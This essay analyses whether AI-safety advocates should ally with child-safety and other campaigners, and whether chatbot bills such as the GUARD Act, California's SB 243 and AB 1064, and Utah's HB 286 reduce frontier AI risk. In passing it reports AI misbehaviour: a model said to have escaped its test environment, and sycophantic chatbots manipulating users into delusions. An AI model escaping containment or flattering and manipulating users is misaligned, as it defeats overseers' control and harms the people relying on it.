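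*Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* also argues that success could do harm. If artists won a law that restricted training to works in the public domain, it might slow AI down, but it might also deprive researchers of data they need to make AI systems share human values. A poor law could also be hard to replace later. Commenters objected that most artists only wanted companies to get permission or pay, and that anything that makes risky products less profitable could help a little. Who is right depends on what a particular copyright bill would do.

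### Allies who don't see the problem

When Miller asked LessWrong readers what they thought of marching with groups focused on present harms, the most developed reply came from a reader who said that the measures that would substantially help are radical. Examples were forbidding private individuals to own more than eight of the chips used to train AI, or negotiating an international pause with China. The reader argued that no government will do such things unless the people involved have a nearly accurate picture of the situation, including that companies are deliberately trying to build something more capable than any human and that nobody has a reliable way to control it. In the reader's view, audiences keep imagining a better chatbot instead, and talk of present harms with no connection to the control problem makes this worse because it brings today's chatbots to mind.

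The same reader said they would feel differently if a helpful and politically feasible policy already existed and only needed votes. By that standard, a coalition can help with safety testing or incident reporting, which may need votes more than understanding. But a treaty with China needs officials who understand why they are signing, and supporters who joined over water use can't give them that understanding.

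Another reader worried about conflationary alliances, whose members back the same demand but mean different things by it. PauseAI's demand sounds simple but is open to this problem. One EA Forum commenter pointed out that halting only the largest models would do almost nothing for people with other complaints about AI, while halting image generators would do almost nothing about extinction. Both groups can still call for a "pause". *You aren't in charge of the Overton Window* predicts that such alliances break up when members work out what the others meant, which it says "always" happens eventually. It cites no record of past alliances to support "always", but the mechanism is believable, and the break is likely to come when a lawmaker asks for precise wording.

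Allies also bring their own demands. One of Miller's readers thought the binding citizens' assemblies Pull the Plug wants would be a disaster because much of the public is misinformed about vaccines and nuclear power. Someone else replied that assemblies pay a small number of delegates to study an issue with experts, which tends to produce reasonable policy. PauseAI UK had separate demands, so its members could march without endorsing the assemblies.

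A related argument is that advocates can lose credibility by speaking out on other causes. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026) imagines an astronomer who warns that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth and then, between television appearances, posts about zoning reform. People would start to wonder how real the asteroid was. The essay is about opinions on subjects unrelated to AI, such as housing or the Middle East. Its argument applies less well to child safety, because an advocate can explain that the company whose chatbot harmed a teenager is also building systems it can't control. The connection to AI risk is weaker for copyright, and weaker still for data-centre water use.

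### Leicht's prediction of capture

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht expects that the founders of a mass movement won't be able to steer it. Technical arguments about losing control of AI won't draw large crowds, so organisers will draw on anger about jobs, inequality, the environment and technology companies. Members will commit to simple demands and treat any change as betrayal. But useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement built a few years ago around pausing at the level of GPT-4, for instance, would now be making an unworkable demand.

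Campaigners for road safety could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. No such count exists for extinction risk, so leaders would struggle to justify a change of course, and people with more popular grievances would take over. Leicht adds that opponents would dismiss real public concern as manufactured once they traced the funding, and would blame moderate experts for the protesters' worst moments. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, similarly told Transformer that passionate people with a poor understanding of the situation would overwhelm the alliance.

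In the same article, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab replied that technical people underestimate the public. She said the climate movement held together despite internal quarrels because its members agreed on an overall goal, but she wasn't sure that groups worried about AI could agree on one. PauseAI's supporters think a pause is that goal, which would make their movement harder to capture than a general one for "safety". Leicht's prediction hasn't come true for PauseAI UK so far. The group was still marching under the word "extinction" nine months after its coalition march, though one group over nine months is weak evidence about mass movements.

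Leicht accepts some forms of coupling. He recommends narrow organisations that speak for one constituency, such as young people, workers or artists, and his model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. He likes that such groups "aren't identifiable as primarily safety-focused", because a scandal in one would do less damage to the rest. This may avoid capture, but it brings back the problem Soares started with. A group whose members care about artists and say so deceives nobody, but if safety funders set it up for another purpose and keep quiet about it, they have built what Leicht warns opponents will expose.

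### Stating the main reason and cooperating anyway

Most of these writers accept alliances in which everyone is open about their motives. In a footnote to *A case for courage*, Soares suggests telling a senator what one believes, offering to explain it, and meanwhile working together "in areas where our interests overlap". *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* does not strongly object to telling the artists, "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason." *You aren’t in charge of the Overton Window* says advocates who work with artists' and taxi drivers' unions should make sure everyone knows their motives differ.

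Advocates in a disclosed coalition like this can rebut the charge of dishonesty as long as they tell lawmakers, as well as their partners, why they joined. If the parents know this and the senator doesn't, the advocate is still misleading the person who will vote. Disclosure also gives the senator an answer when someone alleges that child safety is a cover for regulating AI. But some parents' groups won't want to appear next to a claim about human extinction, so the advocate may lose them.

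The objections about policy are harder to answer this way. Knowing that the advocate fears extinction doesn't give the parents a reason to fear it, and they may still settle for less. Suppose the senator offers them age checks on companion chatbots in exchange for dropping safety tests on the most capable models. The parents have good reason to accept a deal that the advocate has good reason to refuse. If they have been open with each other, they can at least discuss such an offer in advance and agree whether to refuse it together or part ways.

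## Whether child-safety and chatbot bills can reduce frontier risk

In 2026, lawmakers in Washington and Utah advanced bills to keep children away from companion chatbots, while a Utah bill that also covered the most capable models stalled.

A law can reduce frontier risk by letting people outside a company learn what a dangerous model can do or what has already gone wrong with it, or by preventing the company from training, using or releasing the model without meeting some condition. Most of the rules in these bills do neither, though they may help children.

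### The GUARD Act

The main federal bill is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026. It was still awaiting a full Senate vote on 29 June, according to *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), a critique from the technology-policy think tank ITIF.

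The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to disclose that their chatbots are neither human nor professionals, according to Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them towards self-harm or violence.

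The ban depends on age checks, which don't give a company any information about the model. Once children are barred, the company can keep selling the same underlying model to adults and using it in its own research. The disclosure rule doesn't require companies to reveal anything an investigator would need.

The criminal penalties come closer to reducing frontier risk. A company that could be prosecuted for what its chatbot tells a child has a reason to study how the model behaves and make it reliably refuse harmful requests, and some of that work might help with more dangerous requests. But the company could also filter the model's replies or bar everyone under 18, and either would leave the model as capable as before.

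Amendments have moved the bill further from frontier AI. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the earlier version could have covered nearly every chatbot or AI search tool, while the amended one focuses on systems that simulate emotional or interpersonal interaction. EFF still opposes the bill because it ties age checks to users' real identities. The narrower scope probably made the bill easier to support, but it also made it less useful to people concerned about general-purpose models.

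### California's two bills

In September 2025 California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots, and Governor Newsom signed the weaker one, SB 243. StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots* explains that the law requires operators to make clear that their chatbots aren't human and to follow safety rules when a user shows signs of distress or suicidal thoughts. Operators must also report how they handle such cases. Those reports could show officials whether a company is prepared for suicidal users, but not whether its next model could help someone make a bioweapon.

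AB 1064, the bill Newsom vetoed, is more interesting as a model for frontier law. It would have banned companies from offering AI companions to children unless the companions were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. Because that test concerns what a system could do, the law could apply before anyone was hurt. A frontier law could use the same wording with bioweapons in place of self-harm.

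But AB 1064 covered only products offered to children. A company whose model failed the test could have stopped serving children and changed nothing else. Newsom raised a related objection, saying that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products.

Transformer reports that an earlier draft of AB 1064 went further, requiring AI model makers to put their products through a safety audit. Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, preferred that draft. Its chief advocacy officer, Danny Weiss, compared the audits to the tests a child's car seat has to pass before anyone can use it.

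### Whether testing rules would carry over

Transformer's hopeful argument depends on this kind of testing. Companies required to look for ways their products could do harm might also catch a model that could help build a chemical weapon or escape human control. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's online lives at the London School of Economics, prefers rules about product design to rules about particular harms, because design rules can cover risks that nobody has thought of yet. She also pointed out that adults would benefit, since flattery and persuasion work on them too.

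Child-safety and chatbot bills could help with frontier AI by creating a regulator with the power to demand access to models and auditors who know how to test them. Legislators could later add to the list of things to test for. The child-safety tests themselves would be of little use, because checking that a chatbot never encourages an eating disorder doesn't show how well it can break into computers. Audits meant to protect customers could also come too late, after a model has escaped its test environment, as OpenAI's did.

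Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer that federal rules should ideally require transparency and auditing from frontier companies and address risks to children within that framework. He worried about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways", which could pull companies in different directions and leave gaps. His design is probably better, but it doesn't help an advocate whose legislature only wants to talk about children. However, Weiss called age assurance "the linchpin" of most regulation concerning children, and age checks do less about frontier risk than any other provision.

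Leicht's *AI & Child Safety* argues that age checks do little even for children and have failed on every kind of platform that has had to try them. Children lie about their age or pester their parents for an adult account, and some move to products with fewer safeguards. Downloads of VPNs, which can hide a user's location, surged when Britain's Online Safety Act took effect. Age checks also give developers an excuse if a child comes to harm, because they can say that their system worked and that the child, the parents or the school did something wrong. Leicht therefore expected developers to support narrow child-safety rules to relieve the political pressure.

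"Every" is too strong, because a check that keeps out some children hasn't failed completely. But the outcome in California fits the prediction about companies fairly well. Tech groups lobbied aggressively, and the bill that survived put fewer limits on their products.

Leicht still wants to use the policy window that these cases have opened. He thinks the teenagers' suicides raise a larger question about how very persuasive AI systems should deal with people who come to rely on them. He suggests that legislators decide what safety outcomes they want and license private regulators to work out how companies should achieve them. He also warns against rules that assume AI will always be a chatbot, and against tests that companies can train a model to pass. Both warnings apply equally to frontier laws. But Leicht recommends private regulators mainly for near-term harms, so his broader solution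 might not cover a model that escapes control.

A narrow law could also make broader AI legislation less likely. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a sceptical argument that Congress could pass a chatbot bill, claim to have acted on AI and leave harder issues, including existential risk, in partisan gridlock. The article speculates that this is why Senator Ted Cruz, a critic of AI regulation, voted for the GUARD Act in committee. Britain's Online Safety Act is a counterexample to the general argument, since Britain later extended it to chatbots.

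### What Mowshowitz has written about these bills

Zvi Mowshowitz writes a weekly AI newsletter that also appears on LessWrong. He considers extinction or loss of control by far the most important AI risk, but he takes chatbots' current harms seriously as a warning.

In *AI #139* (2025), Mowshowitz discussed people whom chatbots had drawn into delusions. He thought few people were affected so far and the harm was relatively mild. He blamed models such as GPT-4o, which had become prone to flattery through training on simple user feedback. People in his community had correctly predicted that AI systems would manipulate users, he wrote, but had wrongly expected the systems to hold off until they were capable enough to get away with it. He called it extremely fortunate that small versions of future problems are showing up early. On this view, people can learn about frontier risk from chatbot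 cases even if the resulting laws do nothing to reduce it.

The restrictions he has supported are limited. In the same post he agreed that the law should permit AI therapy but require clear disclosure. Zvi, in *AI #156 Part 2* (2026), agreed with the policy writer Dean Ball that forbidding language models from simulating human conversation or showing emotion would be a serious mistake, but thought it "fine to cordon off full companion-style services, if done wisely". He didn't say whom to keep out or what doing it wisely would involve.

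Mowshowitz's comments on SB 243 in *AI #140* (2025) concern its drafting. He was discussing Ball's criticisms of several AI bills that Newsom had signed alongside SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers. Ball had pointed out that SB 243, read literally, would require game developers to have their characters periodically remind players that they aren't human. Mowshowitz cited this as an example of poor drafting but said nobody would try to enforce it that way. Mowshowitz, who had supported SB 53, argued that people who care about existential risk tend to write careful bills, while bills written for other reasons are "usually (but not always) awful".

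That comparison favors his own side, and he supports it only with bills from one state in one year. A carefully drafted law may also still not work, and SB 53 is mild enough that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has found it potentially acceptable as a national standard.

In the same post, Mowshowitz expected growing public pressure to restrict everyday uses of AI, but said these restrictions wouldn't meaningfully reduce the danger of extinction. He was writing about AI restrictions in general, not any children's bill in particular. A week later, in *AI #141* (2025), he called a bill from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal "very aggressive (to say the least)". He didn't name the bill, and it may not have been the GUARD Act.

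Mowshowitz has been warmer about a platform that openly covers both child safety and frontier risk. Alex Bores, then running for Congress, published a list of AI proposals that began with parental controls and age checks for risky services and had a separate section on independent testing of frontier models. Mowshowitz wanted more emphasis on frontier AI and worried somewhat about the licensing and tax proposals, but he called it mostly "a solid list". He is more hesitant about alliances. He complained that the AI industry keeps attacking safety advocates even while some of them defend data centres against false claims about water use. He wondered when advocates should give up and join the industry's other enemies, but said he was "very much not there" yet.

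### Utah's HB 286 and the smuggling charge

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, tried to cover children and frontier models in one bill. HB 286, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required developers of certain AI models to write, carry out and publish plans for public safety and child protection. It would also have required them to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and it would have protected whistleblowers. Deseret News' *Trump White House pressures Utah lawmakers to back off AI transparency law* (2026) adds that companies would have had to report safety incidents to the state's AI office, with civil penalties of up to $3 million.

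These rules could reveal a dangerous frontier model, which nothing in the GUARD Act or SB 243 could do. Outsiders could learn from a risk-assessment summary what a company believes its model could do, and a protected employee could speak up if the summary was false. But the bill would have done much less to restrain companies. Each would have had to follow a plan it wrote itself, and nothing in the main provisions would have stopped it from building a dangerous model and describing the danger honestly.

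The child-protection plans added little to the frontier provisions, which would have been almost as useful without them. Mowshowitz notes that the plans applied to any company with a million monthly users, so they would have covered popular products whether or not the underlying models were dangerous. The plans' value to someone worried about extinction was therefore mostly political.

The bill's public presentation gives little support to opponents' accusation that its supporters were using child safety to disguise AI regulation. The announcement in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* begins with "the most severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence" and credits both AI experts and child-safety groups with helping to write the bill. The bill's official title is about transparency and doesn't mention children.

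The floor debate is a slightly better example for the critics. Utah Public Radio (2026) reports that Fiefia told the House about Adam, a teenager who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. A legislator who heard only that story could have taken HB 286 for a children's bill. But Fiefia also said that the company had rushed the chatbot out and ignored its own safety protocols, and the bill would have required developers to carry out the safety plans they published. The story was therefore an emotional argument for the bill's main provision and did not disguise it.

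The accusation doesn't seem to be why the bill failed. A House committee had supported it unanimously, and its backers said that 90% of Utah voters did too, though most of those voters probably hadn't read it. Then, on 12 February, the White House sent legislators a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and made no complaint about deception. The House majority leader later moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote.

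A White House official told the Financial Times that the problem was the bill's resemblance to SB 53. Mowshowitz called this "exactly backwards". He argued that the administration, which says it fears a different law in every state, should welcome a state that copies an existing one. The strongest objection he saw was to the requirement to file quarterly reports with Utah specifically, which legislators could have fixed. He said he hadn't looked closely at the child-protection requirements.

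Child safety didn't protect the frontier provisions either. Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that Trump's executive order of December 2025 had suggested that state child-safety laws might be spared from federal pre-emption. The White House opposed HB 286 anyway. Utah News Dispatch's *White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance* reports that a separate Utah bill on companion chatbots kept advancing. This is only one bill in one state, but it should discourage advocates who hope a popular cause will help frontier provisions pass despite determined opposition, because the opponents here easily told the two apart.

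### Whether a bad law could be worse than none

Some LessWrong readers doubt that AI-safety advocates should work with child-safety campaigners at all. One commenter wrote that most child-safety activism does a great deal of harm, and that any help it gave with AI would be luck. The commenter didn't say which campaigns were harmful or what harm they did.

One commenter replied that a few of the campaigners' demands, such as keeping Google's Gemini away from children under 13, made no sense as a response to the dangers they themselves worried about. But the commenter argued that children's campaigners are one of the few groups to have won restrictions on AI capabilities that companies enforce. For example, Gemini 2.5 by default blocks more when generating images than when generating text, and the commenter thought this difference wouldn't exist without pressure over children.

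That may be right, although fear of deepfakes and lawsuits could also explain strict image filters. This kind of success is also limited, because a filter only restricts what users can get out of a released model. It might stop someone from getting instructions for a weapon, but it would do little about a model that resists its developers.

A more general objection on LessWrong is that a badly designed AI law can increase the risk it is meant to reduce. The essay against siding with the neo-luddites made this case about copyright. Children's bills could increase risk less directly. Leicht fears that age checks could push teenagers towards developers who take fewer precautions. Those developers would then have more users and money. Heavy-handed rules could also turn AI into a partisan fight. Mowshowitz expects that governments would then, by default, block useful applications of AI while doing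 too little about the systems that could kill everyone.

Nobody has measured either effect, and a ban on AI companions for minors seems unlikely to raise extinction risk much by itself. Mowshowitz also takes some comfort in the fact that most bad bills never become law and that those that get close tend to improve a little on the way. The GUARD Act is one bill that improved, at least for people who feared that it would cover every chatbot.
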